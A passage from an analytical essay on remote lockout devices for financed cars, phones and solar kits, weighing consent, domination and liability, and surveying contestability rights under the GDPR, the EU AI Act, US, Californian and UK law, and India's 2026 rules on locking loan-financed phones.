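Hudson supports the second premise by arguing that a locked-out buyer avoids the towing and storage bill and the indignity of going to the repossession lot. As the earlier comparison with USASF's timetable showed, this holds only if the lender would otherwise have taken the car by then. A milder remedy can also do more harm in total if lenders use it more often. Suppose a lender with 100 high-risk borrowers repossesses ten cars a year, at a cost of $3,000 to each owner. After fitting devices, it repossesses six cars a year and also disables 60 for four days each, which costs each driver $50 a day. Repossessions now cost its borrowers $18,000 and lockouts $12,000, which adds up to the same $30,000 as before.

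Reversing a lockout doesn't undo the harm caused while the car was disabled. Elvy cites a bankruptcy case in which a driver said a lockout device had disabled her car several times, once while she was at a medical appointment after surgery. Still, a reversible lockout is much easier to defend than the device Raskin imagines, which wrecks a truck's engine after a missed payment.

The Ugandan trial supports the fourth premise for solar systems. The premise justifies a particular borrower's lock only if the lender would have refused her without it. A lender that fits a device to every car also binds any customers it would have accepted anyway. Like Varian's fast drivers, those customers lose unless the lender shares its savings. Hudson recognizes this and urges dealers to give better terms to buyers who pay on time, report their payments to credit bureaus and stop charging bogus repossession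 fees, because advocates won't accept benefits that turn out to be "industry smoke and mirrors".

### What is a signature worth?

The law professor Margaret Jane Radin doubts the first premise. She studies boilerplate, standard terms that customers can accept or refuse but not negotiate. Radin (2017) argues in *Access to Justice and Abuses of Contract* that mass-market fine print damages access to justice when it removes people's rights to seek redress. According to Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *New book about boilerplate contracts*, her book *Boilerplate* rejects the two usual defences of such terms, that customers freely consent and that economic efficiency requires them. She would judge a clause by the right it affects, the quality of the customer's consent and how widely firms use it.

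A borrower can still go to court under a lockout clause, but in practice the clause comes close to removing that right, because if she thinks she owes nothing, she has to argue her case while her car won't start.

Elvy cites FTC research from 2020 in which some car buyers said they had to ask finance staff to go through the papers more slowly. Even a buyer who reads every line may be no better off, since subprime borrowers often have to accept the device to get the loan. In an abstract on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, the law professor Aditi Bagchi observes that consumers lack practical choice over standard terms, and that a term used across an industry becomes a form of "mass private regulation".

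Omri Ben-Shahar, who also defended insurers as regulators, disagrees with Radin about how to judge such terms. *Boilerplate and Consent* distinguishes "autonomists" like Radin, who ask whether the terms respect people's freedom, from those who ask whether customers end up better off. Hardly anyone reads the terms for a bank account or a flight either, and most people are content with what they bought. On the second view, a borrower who skipped the clause but got a car she could afford has little to complain about.

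A choice between two prices would show more clearly than a signature whether a borrower accepts a kill switch. Take a $10,000 car loan over 48 months, at 21% without the device and 18% with it. The monthly payments are about $310 and $294. A borrower who chooses the device saves $16 a month, or about $760 over the loan, and shows that the saving is worth the risk to her. If the lender offers only the loan with the device, her signature doesn't show whether she objected to it.

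However, lenders have an honest reason not to offer loans both with and without a device. Adverse selection would lead people who expect to default to choose the loan without one, pushing up its price for reliable borrowers. The lack of a choice therefore doesn't prove that a lender is exploiting anyone. But it does mean that the signature gives the argument little support, so the argument must rely more on the other three premises.

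Consent should count for more between businesses than when one side is a consumer. Scholz, in *Toward a Consumer Contract Law for an Algorithmic Age*, would generally enforce algorithm-set terms between firms, because firms can afford to sue each other and can plan for the risk. Consumers know less about the terms and have no control over them. If the software also draws on data about a person's weak points, its use might amount to undue influence, a legal ground for escaping a contract when someone has replaced her judgement with their own aims. Scholz is writing about how people enter contracts, but the same worry arises in enforcement if a lender locks a nurse's car because its model predicts that she will skip her rent to get it back.

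### Enforcement without slack

Some critics would object to a lockout even if every borrower had read the clause and freely agreed to it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that the law has always been flexible in practice, because officials decide when enforcing a rule is worth the trouble. Devices that stay connected to their makers can remove that flexibility. They also make mistakes harder to escape, because a system that forces people to follow a rule will also force them to follow a wrong reading of it.

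Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, makes a similar case about private contracts. She draws on Stewart Macaulay's 1963 interviews with businessmen, who often left terms vague and didn't insist on their legal rights because they wanted to keep trading with each other. People also use the possibility of a lawsuit to bargain without ever filing one. Levy compares this to a long marriage, in which nobody gains by fighting over every broken promise.

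Poor borrowers depend on enforcement being expensive for creditors, which Levy argues gives them a "buffer". A lender that pays $400 for a tow won't send a truck over a payment that is three days late, but it can disable the car remotely for almost nothing.

That buffer also protects people with a good reason not to pay. Margarita Fuentes's only leverage over Firestone in their dispute about servicing her stove was to withhold payment. If Firestone had been able to switch the stove off, it could have ended the dispute that evening without even a court clerk's stamp.

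The legal scholar Roger Brownsword is concerned that if technology makes a wrong act impossible, people can no longer do the right thing because it is right, or show others that they would. This complicates Hudson's claim that lockouts help buyers build a credit record. Twelve on-time payments made under threat of a lockout are weaker evidence to the next lender that a buyer will repay than twelve made without that threat, especially if that lender has no kill switch.

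Lenders answer that leniency makes loans more expensive. If ten borrowers in 100 each cost the lender $500 by paying late or not at all, it has to add $50 to every loan to cover the loss. Levy accepts that automation can also help people who can't afford to sue. For example, software could return a tenant's deposit on the day it falls due. But the lenders described here have automated borrowers' obligations and rarely their own.

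Raskin proposes writing the exceptions into the code. A lender can issue single-use emergency codes, and the software can be programmed not to lock a car whose owner has filed for bankruptcy. This works for events a computer can look up, but not for a faulty gearbox that justifies holding back a payment.

A waiting period covers more of these cases because nobody has to list them in advance. If a lender charging 20% interest waits 30 days instead of five to lock a car over a $400 payment, it loses about $5.50 in interest and takes on the added risk that the borrower disappears. The wait also gives every borrower back some of the time they had when the cost of a tow truck made lenders slower to repossess.

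### Is there anyone left to appeal to?

In *Big other*, Shoshana Zuboff argues that a monitored contract is no longer a contract. She quotes a later article in which Varian describes a lender instructing a car's monitoring system not to let the car start, and calls such an arrangement an "un-contract". In her view, people make promises because the future is uncertain, and they learn whom to trust by seeing who keeps them. If a machine removes the uncertainty, people no longer need trust or have a chance to build it. Zuboff compares the result to a prisoner's electronic ankle bracelet. She follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt in treating broken promises as something people must accept to live among free people.

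Varian's history of monitoring suggests that a lockout may be legitimate when it lets strangers do business who otherwise wouldn't. James Ritty, a saloon owner whose employees were stealing from him, invented the cash register in 1883. Varian reports a common view that the machine made shopkeepers more willing to hire people from outside the family. Monitoring replaced trust, but it also let strangers work together who otherwise wouldn't have. Subprime lenders and their customers are usually strangers too, and the older alternative to a lockout, sending a repossession agent at night, also involved little personal relationship.

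Real lockouts have also been less automatic than Zuboff describes. In *Smart contracts in pieces*, a 2006 post on his blog Unenumerated, Szabo noted that the starter interrupt device waits for a radio signal from a trusted and legally regulated party. Erin Hayes, the North Carolina driver stranded at work, was able to drive for an hour because someone at the lender could allow it.

Zuboff's objection applies better to a lender that replaces those staff with software. The Chinese experiment with AI callers gives her some support, since borrowers were less likely to keep promises they made to the AI. If that holds more widely, lenders are also worse off when borrowers make promises to software instead of a person.

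Gerhardt and Thaw argue in *Bot Contracts* that automated transactions deny people many of the rights and defences that ordinary contracts give them, but DiMatteo and Poncibó argue in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* that contract law still applies and that courts can still decide afterward whether a term was lawful. The right to sue afterward may be enough for a company with a $2 million dispute, but it is worth very little to a driver who lost $200 in wages over a four-day lockout, because a lawyer would cost more than she could win.

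### A power that nobody uses

In the earlier example, a lender disabled 8,100 of 100,000 cars a month. Someone who counts only harm would look at those 8,100, but the philosopher Philip Pettit would look at all 100,000. Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices whenever he likes, even if he never does. His standard illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may leave her alone for years, but she is still unfree, because her comfort depends on his mood and she has to keep him friendly.

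Elvy makes a related argument about cars, using the term "electronic subjugation". She quotes a borrower who had never paid late but felt that "these people could do whatever they wanted". In *Hanes v. Darar*, a North Carolina case, a lender repeatedly refused a driver's monthly payment and then disabled the car because, Elvy writes, the driver had argued with the lender's wife. She also notes that the lender decides what counts as an emergency unless a statute provides otherwise. A borrower who may one day need the lender to recognise an emergency has a reason to be polite now and not to complain about a billing error.

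Lenders can reply that a borrower can end the lender's power by paying off the loan, that every creditor has some power over a debtor, and that the contract forbids what happened in *Hanes*. Pettit's account leaves room for this reply, because he objects to power that its holder can use at will, and a lender bound by clear rules has less of it. But the rules have to restrain the lender before it acts. If the only check is a lawsuit that the driver can't afford, the lender can still do what it likes.

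Raskin mentions a more radical solution, taking the switch away from the lender. A blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, could confirm each payment and lock the car only under the agreed conditions. This would solve Pettit's problem, since the borrower would know that nobody could disable her car out of spite. But it would make Levy's problem worse, because the lender could no longer choose to be lenient.

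A lender can meet much of both objections with a rule that fixes the earliest date for a lockout and the permitted reasons, and lets staff delay a lockout but never bring it forward. Some favouritism would remain, because staff could grant more delays to customers they like. That is a reason to give everyone a long wait and rely less on staff discretion.

### Four cases

The same clause can be harmless for one product and hard to defend for another:

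| Product | What a lock takes away | What else the person can use | What a lender or seller could fairly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heated seats by subscription | Comfort | A coat | Switch them off when payment stops |
| Financed phone | Contact, banking and perhaps work | A cheap used phone, if she has the cash | Lock it after missed payments, but leave calls and the means to pay |
| Only car in a rural household | Wages, shopping and medical care | Very little | Lock it no earlier than it could reasonably repossess it |
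| Home's electricity | Light, cold food and powered medical equipment | Kerosene or candles | Leave a basic supply on |

A driver who stops paying a subscription for heated seats loses the heating. She may resent paying again for hardware that came with the car, but that is a complaint about price. Elvy's list of subscription features also includes automatic crash notification. The contract and the switch would be the same, but a missed payment could delay an ambulance. A carmaker should judge each function by how badly people need it, not by what the subscription costs.

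When a lender locks a financed phone, the borrower owes money for the device being locked. She can often get by with an older handset. Leaving emergency calls on isn't enough if she needs a banking app to clear the debt. Results from the model in the Mexican study weighed against weaker locks but supported allowing a few missed payments without a lock. A lender could therefore allow those misses and then lock everything except calls, messages and payment.

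Suppose a lender locks a rural borrower's car because she missed a $400 instalment. She lives 20 miles from her job and a hired ride costs $2.50 a mile, so getting to work and back costs her $100 a day. A five-day lockout therefore costs her $500, more than the instalment it is meant to collect. At 20% interest, a five-day delay in payment costs the lender about $1.10, plus some risk of losing the car. The lockout also harms her children and an elderly parent who needs lifts, none of whom signed the loan contract.

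A lender can be justified in locking a car that someone needs. If the law banned the lock and still allowed repossession, the lender would tow the car, leaving the household with no car and a towing bill. Need is a reason to delay both locking and repossession, but once the lender could reasonably take the car, a lock is the kinder choice. Elvy's proposal that state law treat a lockout as a repossession is consistent with this view, because the lender would have to meet the standard for taking the car before disabling it.

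**Electricity.** In *Memphis Light*, the US Supreme Court called utility service a necessity of modern life. The second premise fails for an unpaid power bill, because nobody can repossess electricity that the household has already used, so cutting the supply only adds pressure to pay. Most households have one grid connection and can't go elsewhere, so their consent to the utility's terms means little. A device that limits the supply to lights and a refrigerator would keep some pressure on without spoiling food.

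Locking a solar kit sold on pay-as-you-go terms is easier to defend, since the lender supplied the kit and the lockout leaves the family roughly where it was before getting it. The lockout behind Fenix's school-fee loan is harder to defend, because the lender used a system the family had already paid for to collect a different debt.

Raskin discusses a more extreme version, *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.*, in which a store's contract tied a customer's purchases together as security. He thinks a court could easily find the contract unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, if the furniture also blasted a siren after a missed payment. Fenix's defence is that people with property often borrow against it, and a family whose only valuable asset is a solar system has nothing else to offer. The loans did get more children into school. A loose connection between the debt and the device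 is therefore a reason for a longer wait before a milder lock, but it becomes a reason for a ban when a lender ties everything a customer owns to every debt she has.

The legitimacy of a lockout also depends on who writes its rules. Crootof warns that companies use their terms of service to replace the "law of the state" with the "law of the firm", and that they can make customers accept new terms to keep getting security updates. Buyers who dislike a carmaker's rules for heated seats can choose another carmaker, at least while some don't charge this way. Subprime car buyers have much less power. According to a 2004 Supreme Court opinion that Elvy quotes, used-car buyers negotiate the price while the seller dictates the financing. For cars and power supplies, a publicly accountable body should therefore set the minimum wait before a lockout and the functions that stay on, as Nevada's legislature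 did with its 30-day wait. The lender should publish its own rule before the sale and be unable to tighten it during the loan.

### Where theorists still disagree

If a trial showed that locks left car buyers with better jobs and cheaper loans, Ben-Shahar would consider the locks justified. Radin could accept those results and still object that firms had used standard form contracts to take a legal protection away from millions of people. The argument over autonomy and welfare predates these devices, and a better trial wouldn't settle it.

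Raskin and Elvy disagree about when the law should step in. In *The Law of Smart Contracts*, an earlier version of his article, Raskin (2016) urges legislatures and courts not to discourage smart contracts and to police only egregious cases. In the later version, he wants judges to decide case by case, according to the rights at stake, and reserves outright bans for things like devices implanted in debtors' bodies. Elvy wants legislatures to set limits in advance, including on lenders' ability to require a device as a condition of a loan.

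This dispute is partly factual, because case-by-case policing works if the people a lender harms go to court. The USASF case favours Elvy's approach for cars, since a federal agency brought the suit, seven years after the earliest wrongful lockouts.

Her approach also has a drawback, because lenders that can't insist on the device may raise prices or turn some people away. Whether those people would be worse off depends on what they do instead. Some would buy a cheaper car with cash, some would borrow from a relative, and some would lose a job they need a car to reach. Nobody seems to have measured how many would fall into each group.

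## How can a person contest an automated cut-off?

Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. It requires notice, reasons, access to the data, prompt review by someone who can reverse the decision, and compensation if the decision was wrong.

### One disputed payment

Suppose a borrower owes $400 on the 1st and pays on time by bank transfer, but the servicer credits the money to another customer whose account number differs by one digit. On USASF's schedule, her car beeps from the 2nd and won't start on the 6th. Without the car, she pays $60 a day for rides to work.

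The beeping is poor notice because she may take it for a fault in the car. A text message on the 2nd would give her four days to object while the car still runs. The message also has to give a reason she can answer, not just tell her that her account needs attention. If she learns that the ledger shows no payment for the 1st, she can send her bank's receipt.

The receipt proves that the money left her bank, but not where it went. Only the servicer can see that another account has an extra $400, so someone there has to look. The first person she reaches may be able to read the ledger but not correct it or send the unlock command, in which case she has spoken to a person but hasn't had a review.

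If the servicer takes 30 days to answer, the rides cost her $1,800. After a week they have cost $420, more than the instalment. If she has another $400, she is better off paying again on the first day and asking for a refund later. The lock then gets the lender the disputed money before anyone has looked into the dispute. USASF took more than 120 days on average to correct its double billing, and a refund of the $400 still wouldn't cover her rides.

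*Memphis Light v. Craft*, a 1978 case about a city-owned utility, is a good legal model for avoiding this, though it doesn't bind private lenders. Willie and Mary Craft had bought a former duplex with two sets of meters, and the utility kept billing them twice. It cut them off five times in 1973, and Mary Craft missed work to argue with its staff. The Supreme Court required the utility to give customers notice of how to reach an employee with the power to correct a bill.

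### Article 22 and the two European rulings

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

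A car that won't start affects its owner significantly, and a rule that locks it on a set day is automated even if it uses no AI. A lender could reply that the regulation's preamble describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and that counting days doesn't evaluate anyone. It could also argue that the lockout is necessary for the loan contract, but that is hard to maintain when other lenders collect similar loans without locks. Even if the necessity argument succeeds, the borrower keeps the right to human intervention.

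In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled who owes these duties when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court saw that this left nobody to explain the refusal, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

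The CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a score that lenders rely on heavily (Boardman and Lölfing, *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*). The same reasoning could cover a software vendor that sends a lender a daily list of cars to lock. If the lender's staff approve almost every car on it, as reviewers tend to do, the vendor may be making the decision and would have to give the borrower reasons.

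The woman had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in December 2023 but sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden, which still had to decide whether German law allowed such scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

The judgment also quotes a German rule that would work well for lockouts. The rule gives credit agencies several ways to count an unpaid debt in someone's score. Under one of them, the debtor must have received two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and a warning that the debt may affect their credit record, and must not have disputed the debt. If lenders had to meet those conditions before locking a car, the borrower with the misdirected payment could have stopped the lock by saying that she had paid.

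The second ruling concerns what a company must explain. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the customer can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much she may see.

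A lender can explain a cut-off under a fixed rule in one sentence, such as "Our ledger had no payment for the 1st, and a $400 payment recorded by the 5th would have kept your car on." A model's decision is more awkward to explain. In the earlier example of two late borrowers, the honest explanation to A is that the lender expected her to find the money if it locked her car. She can't show that this is false, though she might well object to being chosen for that reason.

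German contract law offers stronger protection than a right to an explanation. In October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a standard term that let a company remotely block an electric car's leased battery after ending the lease. The court objected in part because the term left the driver to sue to get the car working again, when the company should have had to go to court.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

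The EU's AI Act also lets a person ask a company that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't entitle her to a review of the decision.

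In private finance, the high-risk uses are judging people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), car insurance is not covered. Someone whom a model rates as a bad risk for life insurance can therefore use Article 86, but a driver whose premium doubles because of a telematics model can't.

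The draft doesn't mention lockouts. It defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services, and a model that chooses whom to lock out estimates nearly the same thing. It excludes systems that monitor existing loans solely for a lender's internal prudential purposes, meaning to manage its own financial risk. A lender that uses the predictions to disable cars would struggle to argue that this use is internal. A fixed five-day rule probably falls outside the Act altogether, because the Act doesn't treat simple rules written by people as AI.

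The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc warns that companies may avoid the duty to explain by claiming one of the Act's exceptions for minor tasks. That should be difficult with lockouts, because the exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people, such as a model that predicts each borrower's payments.

Nobody can rely on much of this yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed parts, and Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual written before the change, gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so a lender has a good argument for refusing requests until then.

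Systems already in use on that date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that starts using a lockout model in November 2027 could avoid the duty as long as it makes no significant design changes. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish its final classification guidelines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### The United States, California and Britain

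| Law | Is a lockout a covered decision? | Time the company has |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, if no person decides | One month to answer a request, or three if it is complex |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Perhaps, if a model chooses the borrower | No fixed time |
| US adverse-action notice | Not if the borrower is really late | 30 days to send reasons |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Probably not | 45 days to answer a request, which it can extend |
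| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably, if no person is meaningfully involved | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint |

Every fixed time in the table is longer than the week after which the borrower's rides have cost more than her instalment.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that refuses a loan, closes an account or worsens its terms to give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The rule excludes action taken on an account because the borrower is delinquent or in default, so a borrower who is late isn't entitled to a notice. A borrower who paid on time can argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but she also has to persuade a court that locking her car closed her account or changed its terms.

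The Fair Credit Billing Act gives credit card customers protection that borrowers with ordinary car loans don't get from it. Cardholders can withhold a disputed amount, and the card issuer can't close or restrict the account for that reason while it investigates.

California's privacy agency finalized rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and companies already using such systems must comply by January 1, 2027. A company that lets software replace human judgment in a significant decision must tell people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. Significant decisions include providing or denying a loan, but a lockout does neither because the borrower already has the loan. The state's privacy law also exempts data covered by the federal financial-privacy act, and that includes most of what a car lender knows about its customers.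 Borrowers get more help from California's law on buy-here-pay-here dealers, which requires a final warning 48 hours before a lockout.

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it from February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A lender no longer has to fit a lockout into one of the three exceptions, but it must still tell the customer about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* reports that stricter limits remain for sensitive data. These limits could affect a lender that records borrowers' illnesses to spare them a lockout.

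The UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions probably cover lockouts in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says in *What is ADM* that automated decisions need not involve AI. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, lists access to essential private services among the things a significant decision may affect.

However, the safeguards apply only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". If a lender has an employee approve each lockout, the borrower loses the rights under these articles, unless the approval is a formality. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions from LOTI, London's technology office for local government, says that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. The borrower can also use Britain's new statutory procedure for data protection complaints, in force since June 19,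 2026 according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, but it is not fast.

### When is a check before the lockout worth its cost?

Most of these rights help only after the car is off, so it may be better to check before disabling it. US courts decide how much checking a government owes people with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the cost of that safeguard to the government.

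The test doesn't bind private lenders, but a lender or regulator could sensibly use it to design a lockout rule. A check before a lockout is worth making when p × q × H > C, where p is the share of planned lockouts that are wrong, q is the share of those errors the check would catch, H is the harm of a wrongful lockout and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose an employee spends 12 minutes comparing bank records, reading the call notes and messaging the borrower. At $25 an hour, that costs $5. The lender also waits two days for her reply, which costs $1.50 in interest and added risk, so C is $6.50. If the check catches 80% of errors, it is worth making when p is above these levels:

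| What the lender locks | Harm of a wrongful lockout | Share of planned lockouts that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heated seats | $10 | 81% |
| Phone | $100 | 8.1% |
| Car, at the court's figure in the USASF case | $500 | 1.6% |
| Car of a home nurse who loses a month's wages | $1,500 | 0.5% |

In the earlier example of a servicer with 100,000 loans, 1.2% of lockouts were wrong. At that rate, the full check would be worth its cost for the nurse but not for every car. The cheaper five-minute ledger check covers its cost once 0.5% of lockouts are wrong, so the lender should run it on every car.

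It should then make the full check whenever a borrower objects, because people who object are more likely to be right. Some will object only to gain two days, but at $500 a car, the full check pays for itself even with 60 groundless objections for every valid one.

Two of the Court's reasons in *Eldridge* don't fully apply to automated cut-offs. The Court thought disability cases could be decided on paper because they rest mainly on medical records. A bank receipt can likewise usually settle a dispute over a missing payment, but a claim of hardship may need a conversation. The Court also noted that Eldridge would get his back pay if he won. A lender can't restore a shift that a borrower missed because of a cut-off, so the case for checking beforehand is stronger.

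### Crootof's case for wider liability

As with the ledger check, a lender has little reason to do this calculation fairly unless it can be held liable for the harm. Crootof argues in *The Internet of Torts* that US civil law mostly prevents this. Contracts limit the company's liability, and because the borrower has agreed to remote disabling, she will struggle to claim that the lender interfered with her property. Product liability law covers bad designs, manufacturing faults and missing warnings, but in a lockout the product works as the company intended. In a negligence claim, she must show that the lender owed her a duty of care. If her child has an asthma attack while the car is locked, a judge may also decide that the attack, not the lockout, caused the harm.

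In *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, Crootof proposes that courts refuse to enforce more of the clauses that limit liability, and that they read into each contract a warranty that any remote interference will be reasonable. People injured by a defective interference could sue as they can over a defective product. Some companies would become fiduciaries, who owe special duties to people who depend on them, as doctors and lawyers do. Such a company would have to avoid foreseeably harming customers by cutting off a device, and could not use a cut-off as punishment. In judging causation, courts would weigh how foreseeable and how serious the harm was, so disabling a fitness tracker would rarely matter, unlike disabling a car or a pacemaker.

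She sees this as the next step in an old pattern of courts adapting the law to new technology. When industrial machinery injured strangers in large numbers, courts developed the modern law of negligence. After mass production separated makers from buyers, they let injured people sue manufacturers they had no contract with.

Crootof acknowledges that a towed car can't take a child to hospital either. Courts don't usually make a lender pay for the resulting harm, so it may seem odd to make it pay after a lockout. Part of her answer is that a lockout takes people by surprise, because they rely on a car that worked an hour ago. On that reasoning, a lender that gave a clear warning two days earlier should owe less than one that gave none.

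A more serious objection is that liability would make credit more expensive or harder to get. Crootof accepts that remote control can cut companies' costs, and that they may pass on the savings through lower prices or more lending to risky borrowers. How much liability would reduce these benefits depends on which lockouts it covers. If the servicer with 100,000 loans paid $500 for each of its 100 wrongful lockouts a month, the cost would be 50 cents per loan each month, or $24 over four years, which is unlikely to prevent anyone from getting a loan.

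Liability for correct lockouts would cost much more. If 5% of the servicer's 8,000 correct lockouts a month each caused $1,000 of foreseeable harm, the bill would be $400,000 a month, or $4 a loan. If the riskiest fifth of borrowers accounted for all the lockouts and the lender charged them accordingly, they would pay $20 more a month, or $960 over the loan, and some couldn't afford it. The lender could reduce the bill by waiting longer or asking about hardship before a lockout, as Crootof wants, but it could also stop lending to those borrowers.

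Lenders would also find it hard to predict what interference a judge would consider reasonable, and may charge extra for the uncertainty. A fixed payment for each day of wrongful lockout would be easier to price. The lender would have to credit it to the borrower's account without a lawsuit, so it would also compensate borrowers whose losses are too small to interest a lawyer. It would do little for someone with a serious injury, who would still need the wider liability that Crootof proposes.

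## Who should be able to override a lockout, and when?

An override gives a borrower her car back while she still needs it, whereas a daily payment for a wrongful lockout comes only after she has gone without it. She may control the override herself, for example with a code that starts a locked car for 24 hours, or she may have to phone the lender and persuade its staff to use it. Rules can also exempt some functions from the lock, such as emergency calls on a phone, so that no override is needed.

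### India's rules for locked phones

Indians buy more than a third of their consumer electronics, including phones, on small loans, according to a 2024 study cited in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default* (2026). On August 6, 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2026), issued directions on when commercial banks may lock these devices, which take effect on January 1, 2027. A parallel set of directions applies the same clauses to non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2026).

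A lender may lock only a phone, tablet or laptop that its own loan paid for, and only to collect that loan. A bank therefore can't lock a phone because its owner is behind on a car loan. It also couldn't copy Fenix's school-fee loan, which used a solar system the family already owned as security for new borrowing. The loan agreement has to permit the lock "expressly and unambiguously" and set out the procedure.

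Suppose an instalment falls due on March 1 and the borrower doesn't pay. The lender must send her a notice listing the restrictions to come, but it may not restrict her phone until March 31, when the loan is 30 days past due. From then on it may add restrictions gradually, but it may not block outgoing calls or apply the full set until April 30, the 60th day.

The directions bar lenders from ever blocking certain functions, such as incoming calls, SMS and emergency features. Restrictions also must not stop borrowers from doing their work. Corporate Professionals' *When the Recovery Call Comes* (2026) illustrates this rule with app-based drivers and food couriers. For couriers, the rule comes close to a full exemption, because they need mobile data, maps, the delivery app and outgoing calls.

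The work clause will be hard to apply. The directions bar the lender from using personal data on the phone, such as messages or location history, so it won't know what the borrower does for a living unless she tells it. It is also unclear whether looking for a job counts as work, which matters because people who have just lost a job are especially likely to be behind on payments.

Once the lender receives the money, it has one hour to lift the restrictions. In the earlier example of a borrower whose bank transfer left on the 4th and arrived on the 8th, the hour would start on the 8th. If the lender restricts a phone wrongly, or is to blame for a late release, it owes the borrower ₹250 an hour until it corrects the problem, up to the amount of the loan.

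Other clauses address problems that borrowers have had elsewhere. The borrower must be able to see which restrictions are active at any time, so she can tell a restricted phone from a broken one. After the last payment the lender must give up control of the device, which would have helped the Georgia driver whose car wouldn't start two years after, by his account, he had paid it off. Lenders must also have a policy for borrowers in financial distress, including documented contact before any escalation.

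The directions don't give the borrower a code or button to override the lockout herself. She has to rely on the protected functions and ask the lender for anything else.

### How the rules changed between drafts

In 2024 the Reserve Bank told lenders to stop locking phones, according to reports cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Your phone could be locked if you miss EMI*. The bank's draft recovery rules of February 12, 2026, were mainly about the conduct of debt collectors. Lenders and others then asked for permission to use locks, according to the Reserve Bank of India's May 20 press release, *RBI Issues Revised Draft Amendment Directions on ‘Conduct of Regulated Entities* (2026). The May draft (Reserve Bank of India, 2026) allowed locks with strict limits, and the August text relaxed several of them.

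In its *Submission on Draft Reserve Bank of India* (2026), the Finance Industry Development Council (FIDC), a trade body for non-bank lenders, set out what its members wanted.

| | May draft | What FIDC asked for | Final directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restriction | 90 days past due | 30 days | 30 days, with the full set at 60 |
| Notice | At 60 days, with 21 days to pay, then 7 more | At 7 days, with 15 days to pay | Timing left to the loan agreement |
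| Internet access | Protected | Protected | Not on the list |
| Work use | No separate rule | No request | Protected |
| Late release | ₹250 an hour, no cap | ₹250 once | ₹250 an hour, capped at the loan |

FIDC's main argument was about the size of the loans. A typical loan is ₹25,000, with instalments of about ₹2,500 and an average term of around nine months. A 90-day wait is a third of that term, and FIDC warned that borrowers would use the delay to sell the phone or pass it on. It also overstated the delay by describing the draft as 60 days before notice followed by 90 more. The 60 days and the notice periods of 21 and 7 days added up to 88 days, within the 90.

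The argument for a shorter wait is reasonable for such small loans, though FIDC gave no figures on how many more borrowers would default. FIDC wanted to lock phones at 30 days while leaving incoming calls and the internet alone. The final directions allow the earlier date but also drop the internet from the protected list, which is more than lenders asked for. Many Indians pay their bills through apps, so a borrower without mobile data may be unable to send the payment that would unlock her phone.

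After the press first reported the plan in September 2025, Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a technologist, argued against any phone lock in the Deccan Herald article *A phone locking app controlled by private lenders is a bad idea*. They wrote that a lock takes away a borrower's means of finding work or receiving wages, and that someone who needs credit to buy a phone has no real choice about consenting. They preferred better credit checks and flexible repayment.

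They also pointed out that lenders would probably use mobile device management software, which companies use to control their employees' phones. It can read messages, extract logs and install apps, so if lenders promise to use it only for locking, someone has to check that they do.

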